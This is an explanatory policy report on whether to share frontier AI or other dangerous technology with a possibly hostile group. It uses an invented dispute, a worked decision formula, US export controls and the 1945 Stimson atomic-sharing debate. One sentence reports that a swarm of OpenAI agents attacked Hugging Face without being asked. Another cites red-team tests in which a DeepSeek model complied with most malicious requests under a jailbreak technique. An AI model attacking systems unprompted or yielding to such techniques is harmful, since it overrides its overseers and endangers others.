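# Whether to Give Advanced AI and Other Powerful Technology to a Group That May Misuse It

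## The choice between giving, refusing and setting conditions

Technology transfer means passing equipment, know-how or the use of a machine to someone who wants it. Most of it is ordinary trade. It becomes a security problem when a technology with peaceful uses can also be used to kill or coerce on a large scale, and the people asking for it may intend to use it that way. Governments have faced this problem with nuclear reactors since the 1950s. The most active dispute today is over artificial intelligence (AI). The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced chips to China, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

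In this report, the holder is the party that has the technology and decides whether and on what terms to share it. The requester is the group that asks for it, whether a state, a movement or a people. A transfer gives the requester the technology or the use of it. Misuse means using it to attack, coerce or cause mass harm, including in a later war against the holder. The decision is easy when the requester is harmless, and fairly easy when it is dangerous but too weak to contest a refusal. It is hard when the requester might do great harm with the technology but might also respond to a refusal by starting a war that the holder could lose.

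### An invented case and four answers

The following dispute is invented, because readers may have loyalties in a real one. Eighty years ago, a coastal state drove a people out of their river valleys and settled its own citizens there. The survivors regrouped in the hills, and their descendants now have a government, a disciplined army and missiles that can reach the coastal cities. Companies in the coastal state have built a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models in existence. It can help design drugs and run a power grid, but it can also find weaknesses in a port's software or help a trained biologist make a pathogen. The hill government asks for the model. Its envoys talk about hospitals, and they add that a people who lost their land will not tolerate the same neighbour shutting them out of the defining technology of the age.

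One minister in the coastal cabinet wants to refuse. She argues that the hill people may well be right about the valleys, but that a just grievance does not make a weapon safer. A colleague wants to share the model first and ask for nothing in return. He thinks eighty years of suspicion will not end until one side makes the first concession, and that the side with the better technology risks less by doing so. The defence minister doesn't expect sharing to end the suspicion, but he believes that refusal means war and that the coast might lose it. He would hand over the model because that would do less harm than the war. The foreign minister would give the hill government the model in return for limits that the coast can check and enforce.

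Whether the coast shares first or gives way, on the day of the transfer the hill government receives the model and promises nothing. But the two choices rest on different reasons, and different evidence would overturn them. Proof that the coast would easily win a war would defeat the case for giving way but would not affect the case for sharing first.

Governments and researchers have written versions of the foreign minister's bargain. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an international body whose members would receive safe AI technology as an incentive to accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. On a smaller scale, a US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 attaches conditions to chip exports: the buyer must screen its customers, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant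 must list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

A holder also has choices outside the four. It can compensate the requester without giving it the technology. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, distinguishes between sharing resources, access and profits, and a holder can share profits without handing over a model. The holder can also stop building the technology. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four paths for advanced AI and rate the risk of misuse and war under each. They rate the risk of misuse low and the risk of war high for both a US government project to dominate AI and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Light regulation, which they expect to end in the open release of very capable models, gets a high rating for misuse and a middling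 one for war. Only an internationally agreed halt gets a low rating for both. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt, and the ratings are their own judgement. Still, the ratings illustrate the coastal cabinet's difficulty, which is that several of the ways to keep a dangerous technology from others make a fight more likely.

### What the requester would receive

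"The model" only loosely describes what the hill government wants. The holder could provide hardware (chips and servers), rented computing, access to a model that stays on the holder's machines, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with suitable hardware can run), or know-how. These differ greatly in how easily the holder can take them back.

*Democratising AI* (2023) describes several arrangements between full secrecy and a public download, including hosted access, access for approved users only, and downloads with some components missing. These may keep some of the benefit of outside study while reducing the risk of misuse, although the paper warns against judging them by their stated intent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a jointly owned international model with two possible forms of access. Users everywhere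 could query the model directly, or a licensed body in each participating state could hold a copy and serve that country. The hill government faces a similar choice between using a machine on the coast and owning one in the hills.

American law has been moving towards treating all of these as exports. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two new features of the order. The department treated the model itself as the controlled item, whereas an earlier rule had covered only weights, and it treated remote access as a release of technology, contradicting three of its own advisory opinions. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice,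 so it temporarily switched the models off for everybody. Two weeks later the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for one of the models.

In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control office, extended the controls to rented computing. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power.

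The transfer of know-how is the hardest kind of transfer to notice. It can happen even in joint research on AI safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that such research may advance a rival's capabilities, and that a study of how AI might attack a country's infrastructure may require researchers to disclose how that infrastructure works.

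### Two meanings of a "more capable opponent"

The defence minister's argument assumes that the coast faces a more capable opponent, which could mean either of two situations. In the first, the hill army could already beat the coast without the model. Refusing then risks a war the coast would probably lose, and handing over the model adds to an advantage the hill army already has. In the second, the coast would win today, but the model would make the hill army stronger than the coast. Refusing then risks a war the coast would probably win, while handing over the model creates the opponent the coast fears. The hill government may sincerely promise to leave the coast alone, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

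The argument "We could not win, so we had better hand it over" applies when the requester is already stronger. People easily extend it to cases where the transfer itself would make the requester stronger. In those cases, acting on the argument would create the danger used to justify the transfer.

A weak requester may still attack because it expects to be even weaker next year. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an argument against racing to build AI that far surpasses humans, cites a war game in which the states that had fallen behind regularly went to war with the leader. A war game shows only what its players thought plausible, which falls short of evidence about real governments. The states that were behind feared what the leader would do to them with its own AI, and getting an account on one of the leader's hosted models may not ease that fear.

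### A rule for the decision

The ministers can set out their disagreement in one line. Transfer the technology if

m_T·D − B < w(C + qL) + (1 − w)·a·m_R·D

where

- m_T is the chance that the requester misuses the technology after a transfer;
- D is the harm that misuse would do;
- B is the benefit of the exchange to the holder, such as trade, goodwill or shared research;
- w is the chance that refusal brings war;
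- C is the cost of that war, whoever wins;
- q is the chance that the holder loses it;
- L is the further loss that defeat would bring;
- a is the chance that, if refusal brings no war, the requester gets the technology anyway, by building, buying or stealing it;
- m_R is the chance that it misuses the technology in that case.

The left side is the expected net harm of a transfer, which is the chance of misuse times the harm it would do, minus the benefit. The right side is the expected harm of refusal, which has two parts. With chance w there is a war, which does harm C whatever the outcome and a further L if the holder loses. With chance 1 − w there is no war, but the requester may still get the technology by another route and misuse it. Arguments for refusing often leave out this risk of misuse.

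Suppose the coastal cabinet agrees on these values, in arbitrary units: D = 1,000, B = 20, w = 0.05, C = 300, q = 0.4, L = 500, a = 0.5 and m_R = 0.1. A war would do 300 + 0.4 × 500 = 500 units of harm on average, so a 5% chance of war adds 25 to the expected harm of refusal. Misuse by another route adds 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 47.5, for a total of 72.5. The expected harm of a transfer, minus its benefit, is 1,000 × m_T − 20, so a transfer is better only if m_T is below 9.25%. In this example, the threat of war raises that threshold less than the chance that the hill government gets the model anyway does.

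| Change to the example | Transfer only if m_T is below |
|---|---|
| None | 9.25% |
| Refusal works better (a = 0.1) | 5.45% |
| War is likelier (w = 0.2) | 16% |
| Misuse is ten times as harmful (D = 10,000) | 5.2% |
| Misuse is a hundred times as harmful (D = 100,000) | 4.8% |

In the last two rows, the threshold approaches a floor of (1 − w)·a·m_R, here 4.75%. Dividing the rule by D gives this floor plus a remainder, (B + w(C + qL))/D, which shrinks as D grows. The benefits of trade and the cost of the war appear only in the remainder, so they have almost no influence on the threshold when the harm is large enough. Under this rule, someone who thinks misuse could kill most of humanity cannot justify a transfer by pointing to the cost of an ordinary war.

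This changes if defeat would be a catastrophe as bad as misuse. L then grows along with D, so the product w·q stays in the threshold and raises the floor to 6.75%. The defence minister therefore has to show that losing the war would be a disaster on the same scale as the misuse he is prepared to risk, which he might be able to do if the requester has nuclear weapons.

The value of a can change the threshold far more. If the hill government is certain to get the model soon (a = 1) and is no more likely to misuse a gift than a model of its own (m_R = m_T), the threshold rises to 90%, because refusing risks war and prevents almost no misuse.

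The rule also applies to the other two ministers. The one who would share first believes that the gift itself lowers m_T. The foreign minister expects limits to lower it, and hopes that an offer with conditions provokes less anger than a flat refusal. If the hill government rejects the conditions, the result is the same as if the coast had refused, including whatever chance of war a refusal brings.

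### Where the numbers would come from

These quantities have to be estimated, and some combine others. The chance of misuse, m_T, is the chance that the requester tries to do harm multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which studies how armed groups pick up skills from war zones, treats the two separately and predicts that transfers of capability will improve execution without adding to motivation. If there is one chance in five that some future hill government attempts an attack, and an attempt using the model would have a 60% chance of success, m_T is 12%, which is too high for a transfer in the basic example. The old dispossession affects the chance of an attempt and the model affects the chance of success, so a cabinet that argues only about whether the hill people are still angry leaves out the second factor.

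The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with giving poorer regions and outside researchers access to AI. It adds that for models "not capable enough to be dangerous" these benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the report as saying that the benefits may outweigh the risk, but omits the restriction to models that are not dangerous. For a frontier model, the decision depends on whether the model meets that restriction, because a large B can decide the matter only while D is small.

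The first weeks after the American rule of November 2026 provide some early evidence on the effects of refusing. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, that remote access provided nearly a quarter of China's supply of compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) and smuggled chips another fifth. Controls on hardware alone had therefore left China with other ways to get compute. *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), from the US government's broadcaster VOA, relays a report that the next model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, due in November, could slip into 2027 or later. Such reports suggest that the rule may delay Chinese models, but not that it can prevent them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* models the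 gap in compute between the two countries under robust American enforcement. In 2030 the United States has 17 times as much as Chinese firms if China's own chip production grows weakly, and five times as much if it grows well. American enforcement is the same in both projections, and the size of the gap depends mostly on what China can build for itself.

The rule does not show the value of delay. A refusal that eventually fails can still be worthwhile if somebody uses the extra time to prepare. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the limited time to prepare defences before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Suppose the coast uses that time to patch its ports and stock vaccines, and this halves the harm from a model that the hill government obtains later. The threshold in the basic example then drops from 9.25% to about 6.9%.

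The chance of war is the least certain estimate, because it depends on what the requester believes. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives reasons to doubt that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it powerless. Influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of model will lead to superintelligence, and spying on a laboratory reveals its progress more readily than the consequences of its success. A government that does not expect to be left powerless has little reason to go to war over the technology.

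### What the rule leaves out

The decision rule allows only war or peace after a refusal, but most quarrels end somewhere in between. Washington presented the November rule as a matter of national security. When it appeared, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching that idea and promised "necessary measures". The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes the tacit bargain at risk, in which China supplied critical minerals while the United States held off new technology restrictions. Whoever is right, such retaliation harms the holder, and a fuller decision rule would add that harm to the right-hand side, raising the threshold.

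A more serious fault is that the rule treats w as a fact about the requester, like the size of its army, when w also depends on the holder. If the hill government learns that the coast decides this way, it has a reason to look more warlike, because a rise in w from 0.05 to 0.2 moves the threshold from 9.25% to 16%. An easily made threat could get it the model, and other groups would learn from this. A holder with a reputation for ignoring threats might face fewer of them, but it might also one day ignore a real one.

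The rule also adds up expected losses without separating those that can be undone from those that cannot. The coast can refuse today and agree next year, but it cannot take back the weights once it has handed them over, and no later gain makes up for a released pathogen. That gives the cabinet a reason to require a wider margin than the one in the formula before it takes an irreversible step. The same argument applies to refusal if refusal starts a war, because deaths in a war cannot be undone either.

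Because the numbers are so uncertain, the rule is most useful for identifying where the ministers disagree. They disagree about whether refusal keeps the technology away from the requester, and whether groups that receive such technology actually misuse it. They also disagree about whether refusal leads to war and who would win, and about whether a holder can trust a group it has wronged.

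## The case for refusing

The minister who wants to refuse can accept that the hill government is probably harmless and still advise the coast to keep the model, because a refusal is easier to reverse than a transfer.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose the coast puts the chance that the hill government is harmless at 80%. A transfer to a harmless requester brings a gain of 20, a transfer to a dangerous one brings a loss of 200, and refusing brings nothing either way. (These numbers are invented too, on a new scale.) Giving the model now is worth, on average,

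0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 200 = −24

so the coast should not do it. Now suppose the coast can wait and run a test that costs 5 and reveals for certain which type of government it faces. It then gives the model only to a harmless one, and the plan is worth

0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11

With the test, a request that the coast should have turned down becomes one that it will probably grant.

Waiting can be better than giving now, even when giving now looks worthwhile. If the chance of danger is only 5%, giving now is worth 9, but testing first is worth 14. A minister who is 95% sure of the hill government's good intentions could therefore still ask for a delay. Testing first is better whenever the chance of danger is above 2.5%, because the test reduces the payoff by 5 but saves the coast an average loss of 200 times that chance.

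Delay may reduce the plan's value more than the test itself does. If half the gain is lost while hospitals in the hills go without the model, the plan is worth only 3. The risk of war matters more. If a war counted as a loss of 500 on this scale and waiting raised the chance of war by seven percentage points, waiting would lose its whole advantage over an immediate transfer.

The most doubtful assumption is that the test reveals the truth. The hill government knows that the coast is watching, and a government planning an attack has at least as much reason to behave well as a peaceful one. If s is the chance that a dangerous requester passes, the plan is worth 11 − 40s, which falls to zero when s reaches 27.5%. If every dangerous requester passes, the plan is worth −29, which is the value of giving the model away at once minus the loss from running a useless test.

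Watching the requester for longer may not help, because it only has to behave well until delivery. A useful test has to require something that a dangerous government would be much less willing to do than a harmless one. Giving up the missiles is a poor test, because a harmless government that feared the coast would hate to give them up too.

The minister can admit all this and still refuse, because without a working test she again faces the original choice between 0 and −24. But she can no longer honestly tell the envoys "not yet".

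### How far each choice can be undone

Once someone has copied a model's weights, nobody can take them back. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on American and Chinese competition in AI, points out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also strip out its safeguards. Access to a model hosted on the holder's machines is much easier to withdraw. Anthropic took its Fable model offline within a day of the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, as ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts. Irreversibility is therefore a far weaker reason to refuse a group hosted access than to refuse it the weights.

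Even so, the requester keeps whatever it made or learned before the holder switched the model off. It may also have used the model's answers to train its own model, a method called distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. China's commerce ministry rejects such claims as groundless and says many AI companies use distillation, according to KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference, because following closely also includes spying, reading published research and adopting methods that American companies have already shown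 to work.

Refusal can be hard to undo as well. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, warns in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that chip controls may speed up China's production of its own advanced chips and rearrange supply chains so that later controls no longer work. Anthropic sees little evidence that Chinese chipmakers will catch up. If Ding is right and the coast waits until next year to agree, the hill government may no longer need the offer.

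The strength of the case for refusing depends on how soon AI changes the balance of power. Ding argues that if this takes a decade or more, the side effects of refusing have time to build up and the benefits shrink. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and says that a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks. Ding replies that the predicted date keeps moving. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted 2026 or 2027. Ding also found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics.

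His history is good evidence about whole armies and economies, but weaker evidence about attacks that need no army. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) stresses that nobody had asked them to. A requester that wanted a model for that kind of attack would not have to reorganise its army first.

### Who will have the technology later

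A test can assess only the government in power at the time. Suppose the hill government is harmless today but has a 3% chance each year of being replaced by a dangerous one. Over twenty years, the chance that a dangerous government comes to power at least once is 46%. Leaders can also change for the better, but a holder that has refused can still agree when that happens.

The twenty-year period may be too long for AI, because models become outdated quickly. If better defences make the transferred model harmless after three years, the same 3% a year adds up to less than 9%. But a pathogen design that the model had helped to produce would stay dangerous for longer.

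A recipient may also be unable to keep the technology from its own government. In January 2025 Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, described the staff of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as curious researchers who want to make useful technology. He still wanted to keep chips from them because they answer to an authoritarian government. Anthropic argues in its paper that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Mythos, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of a system that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. Ding grants that this argument has some merit, since Chinese regulations may require companies to report such vulnerabilities to the state. But he adds that the regulations are vague about whom they cover, and that Chinese researchers still help disclose vulnerabilities.

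Giving a model to a trustworthy recipient can still lead to harm, because others may steal or divert it. In the waiting example, a transfer to a harmless government gains 20 units. If there is a 10% chance that thieves take the model and do 200 units of harm, the expected loss is also 20, so the coast can expect no net gain from the transfer. Hardware can be diverted too. Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

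In the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang aim mainly to stop terrorists and other rogue actors from misusing AI. They want governments to track advanced chips as they track the material for nuclear bombs, help protect model weights from theft, and see that developers build in safeguards against misuse. For rivalry between the great powers, they rely more on deterrence.

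American policy has sometimes mixed the two concerns. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general worry about the misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 narrowed to a worry that China might misuse it and might also gain "unspecified advantages" by being first to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. The sweeping chip controls of October 2022 followed. Fear of theft is a reason to refuse anyone with poor security, including an ally, while fear of losing one's lead is a reason to refuse a rival even if its security is excellent. A government that confuses the two can use the risk of terrorism to justify holding back a competitor.

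### Whether a lead buys safety

Refusing also gives the holder a period in which nobody else has the technology. The coast could use that time to repair its ports, but AI companies make this argument mostly about their own work. A developer with no close rival can hold a model back, test it and fix the problems it finds.

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a 12-to-24-month lead over China by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation. It argues that in a close race, companies on both sides would release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

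The paper backs this with evidence about Chinese safeguards. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. In tests by a US government centre, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models at the frontier. But the argument depends on American companies becoming more careful when they are further ahead, and the figures don't show that they do.

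In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that a further "year or two" spent on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. When people first proposed a slowdown in 2023, he writes, models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, but that is no longer true. He also thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. On this view, keeping chips from China is what allows democracies to be cautious at home. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) examines Amodei's passage on this limit at length.

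In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) urges Washington to seek safety coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He rejects a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. To people who say that China rules out any caution, he answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with this answer in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. To restrain China, Amodei asks for three bills, MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security.

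The lead over China is now six or seven months by ChinaTalk's estimate, which is too short for a slowdown of a year or two if China continues at full speed. A lead of 18 months would allow a year's delay and leave six months. The holder cannot use those twelve months for safety work and also keep them as a military advantage, and Amodei has wanted a lead for both purposes. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that a temporary lead could become a lasting one because AI helps to build better AI. He said the aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that China should still share in the medical and scientific benefits. But a requester that reads about a lasting lead has little reason to believe the refusal is temporary.

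ChinaTalk suggests that a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than Amodei fears. If following American work saves Chinese companies about six months, and American companies hold each model back for six months, the Chinese lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. The holder would then need a smaller lead before it could be careful. ChinaTalk expects this partly because China is short of chips, so the argument does not make the controls irrelevant.

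A lead over China also does not reduce competition at home. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a few American companies racing each other for customers and investors, with Anthropic currently ahead. If OpenAI is a few weeks behind, a two-year lead over DeepSeek does not make it any easier for Anthropic to delay a release. Amodei proposes that companies in democracies agree on limits, but he concedes that some forms of agreement are legally difficult and need government support. In September, President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (NDTV, *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). A government that takes this view may build a lead and use none of it for safety.

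Ding is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He cites a theoretical study of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, which found that when each team knows only its own progress, adding teams makes the race more dangerous if their capability is low and less dangerous if it is high. He also warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety, particularly if it comes to depend on checks built into the chips. Bauschard questions what the lead is supposed to be in, since one country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and trained engineers. A lead in frontier models is enough for the safety argument, but the claim that whoever leads will dominate militarily requires much more. Bauschard finds that Amodei asserts this claim without demonstrating it.

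### Whether the holder is the safer party

Anthropic has a financial interest in this argument because it sells models in competition with Chinese companies and gains if they have fewer chips, whether or not the security case is sound. Karpf notes that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and talks of a potential market of $30 trillion. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to giving him so much power over the outcome. The arithmetic in the waiting example is the same whoever does it, but the inputs depend on who chooses them, so readers should want independent support for claims such as the scale of Chinese distillation. The FBI and two other American agencies made a similar accusation in September, but the US government is also a party to the dispute.

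The hill people would make the more basic objection that the coast is the dangerous party. The cabinet's decision rule includes the harm the hill government might do with the model but not the harm the coast might do. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the coast, as sole owner, would use the model to finish what it started eighty years ago, doing 1,000 units of harm on the scale of the original rule. If the hill government had the model too, that chance might fall to 1%. Somebody who cared equally about both peoples would then credit the transfer with preventing 40 units of expected harm, and the threshold in the basic example would rise from 9.25% to 13.25%.

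Amodei expects such a balance to make things worse. The News' *Anthropic CEO urges US to block AI chip sales to China* reports his view that two countries with equally powerful AI would be less stable than two nuclear powers, since each might believe that it could win. Bauschard fears the opposite case, in which China faces an overwhelming American lead and acts because it thinks it will soon lose the chance. Neither prediction is based on a historical case of two AI powers.

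Amodei partly agrees with his critics about the danger from those who hold powerful AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he imagines an automated army that obeys unlawful orders. He proposes legal oversight of autonomous weapons and a ban on using fully autonomous ones domestically. However, he accepts a legitimate case for using them to defend against foreign adversaries, so the ban would not reassure a requester in another country.

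He offers outsiders membership in a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips freely with each other, deny them to adversaries, and admit any country that met the coalition's standards, one of which is rejecting AI-powered repression. To meet that standard, the Chinese government would have to change how it governs its own people, which is a far larger demand than a promise not to misuse a model.

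Chinese officials and commentators see the policy as an attempt to hold their country down. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry took Amodei's September essay as proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. The state-backed Global Times added that shutting China out would raise the risk of somebody losing control of AI. These critics have a stake in the outcome, but Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute in the United States raises the same difficulty. In KNBA's report, she asks what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricts China's access to compute.

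## The case for sharing first to win trust

The minister who would share first believes that refusing would help create the danger it is meant to prevent. In this view, the hill government will conclude that the coast means it harm, build its own model, and end up with the technology and a new grievance. American and British leaders argued about this in 1944 and 1945, when they had to decide what to tell the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany, about the atomic bomb.

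### Bohr's proposal

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, advised the Allied bomb project. He wanted Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell Stalin about the project before the weapon was finished, and to open talks on international control. He did not want them to hand over the design. Bohr thought an ally might believe an offer of international control if it heard about the bomb early, but would take the same offer as a threat if it first learned of the bomb after it had destroyed a city.

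Churchill met Bohr in May 1944 and disliked him. Roosevelt was friendlier that August, but in September he and Churchill rejected the idea at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. Churchill (1944), in *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister*, described the rejected proposal as a suggestion that "the world should be informed", which is much broader than privately telling one ally. The copy in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) also includes an order for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

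Churchill also rejected initiatives from his own officials. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) attributes this to his desire for integration with the United States and his "dim understanding" of how much the bomb would change. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Britain and the United States had each promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Including Stalin would have ended that exclusive partnership.

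### What Stimson proposed to share

In April 1945, Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, told the new president, Harry Truman, that he did not expect the atomic monopoly to last (Wellerstein, *The Most Awful Responsibility*). In July he still wanted to go slowly with any disclosure until the Soviet Union put into practice a constitution protecting its citizens. By September he had dropped that condition, arguing in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) that the Soviet government would resent a demand for internal change so much that the change would become less likely. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies makes a similar demand, because it tests how a government treats its own people.

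Stimson suggested that the United States, after talking to Britain, make a direct offer to the Soviet Union. The United States would stop making and improving atomic bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would impound its existing bombs if all three governments agreed not to use one without the others' consent, which would have given the Soviet Union the veto that Britain already held. The three might also share the benefits of later work on commercial and humanitarian uses of atomic energy.

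Stimson did not offer the Soviet Union a bomb or instructions for making one. Patterson pointed out in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that the plan left out the "secret ordnance procedures" for producing atomic weapons. Most of what Stimson offered depended on the Soviet Union doing the same, so his position was closer to the coastal foreign minister's than his reputation suggests. But the foreign minister wants limits that the coast can enforce, and Stimson's memorandum doesn't mention inspection. He relied on a frank approach, without threats, to make the Soviet Union a partner that would keep the bargain.

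Stimson's advisers believed that the Soviet Union could build a bomb without help in four to twenty years. He thought the exact date mattered much less than whether the Soviets would be "willing and cooperative partners" when they had it. In terms of the coastal cabinet's rule, he thought that a, the chance that the requester gets the technology anyway, was close to 1, and that m_R, the chance that it then misuses the technology, depended on how the holder had behaved. With a = 1 and the other values of the basic example unchanged, a transfer is better if m_T is below 14%. If a refusal embitters the hill government enough to raise m_R from 10% to 30%, the threshold rises to 33%.

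Stimson's argument is also an objection to the case for waiting, which assumes that the requester's character stays the same while the holder studies it. Stimson thought delay would make it worse. "The only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him," he wrote, and the surest way to make him untrustworthy was to show distrust.

### The Cabinet's answer

The Cabinet discussed the question on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. The notes in Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) list six people who simply agreed with him and three who wanted to keep the secret. Another three wanted more time, including J. A. Krug, who agreed with Stimson but proposed a six-month cooling-off period. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, calls the Cabinet "unenthusiastic" in its history of the episode, which seems inconsistent with these notes. But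 OSTI also says the meeting mostly discussed sharing information, whereas the core of Stimson's plan was a direct approach to Moscow. Some who agreed with him may therefore have been supporting only the sharing of information. Truman had to remind the meeting that they were considering an exchange of scientific knowledge, not industrial knowledge.

Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, asked whether the United States would give everything and receive nothing. That is a good objection to a gift but a weaker one to a halt that binds all three countries. Clinton Anderson, the agriculture secretary, disputed the forecast. According to an archive's summary of his letter to Truman, *Pages 10-14 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he doubted that Russia could develop a bomb and credited Americans with a unique genius for technology. If he had been right,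 *a* would have been low and refusal would have looked much better.

James Forrestal, the navy secretary, gave the bluntest reply. *General of the Cold War* (Wilkins, 1952), a hostile review of Forrestal's published diaries, quotes him as doubting that the United States should try to buy Russian sympathy: "We tried that once with Hitler. There are no returns on appeasement." Wilkins places the remark at the Cabinet meeting, but the official notes record only that Forrestal promised a memorandum. According to the summary of his written advice in *Pages 67-68 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he urged Truman to bide his time or, failing that, to take the question to the UN Security Council.

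Part of Forrestal's argument was that Russians were "essentially Oriental in their thinking", which is a prejudice, not evidence about Soviet policy. His comparison with Hitler deserves more attention, because generosity will not make a government trustworthy if it treats each concession as a sign of weakness. Stimson's maxim about men does not cover that case. But Forrestal assumed that Stalin's government was of this kind, which was the point in dispute.

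James Byrnes, the secretary of state, tried a third course, keeping the bomb and using it as an implied threat. Stimson had warned against negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip". That same month in London, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov didn't stop stalling. The conference made little progress, and OSTI says Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon. His failure supports Stimson's view that hints of force would not soften the Soviets, but it doesn't show that trust would have softened them.

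Truman never made Stimson's offer. Polls in late September found that about 70% of the public, and over 90% of the congressmen questioned, opposed sharing atomic secrets. In October Truman said the United States would not share the engineering details with other nations. In 1946 Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that stopped the sharing of atomic information even with Britain, so if Truman had promised Stalin an exchange of information, he might not have been able to deliver it.

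### Whether an offer would have changed Stalin's course

Soviet intelligence had known about British bomb research since 1941, and a small Soviet project began under the physicist Igor Kurchatov in 1943. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos as part of the British team, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put a special committee in charge of a crash programme. Lavrenti Beria, head of the NKVD (the Soviet interior ministry), led the committee. Stimson wrote his memorandum three weeks later. The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, just under four years after the memorandum.

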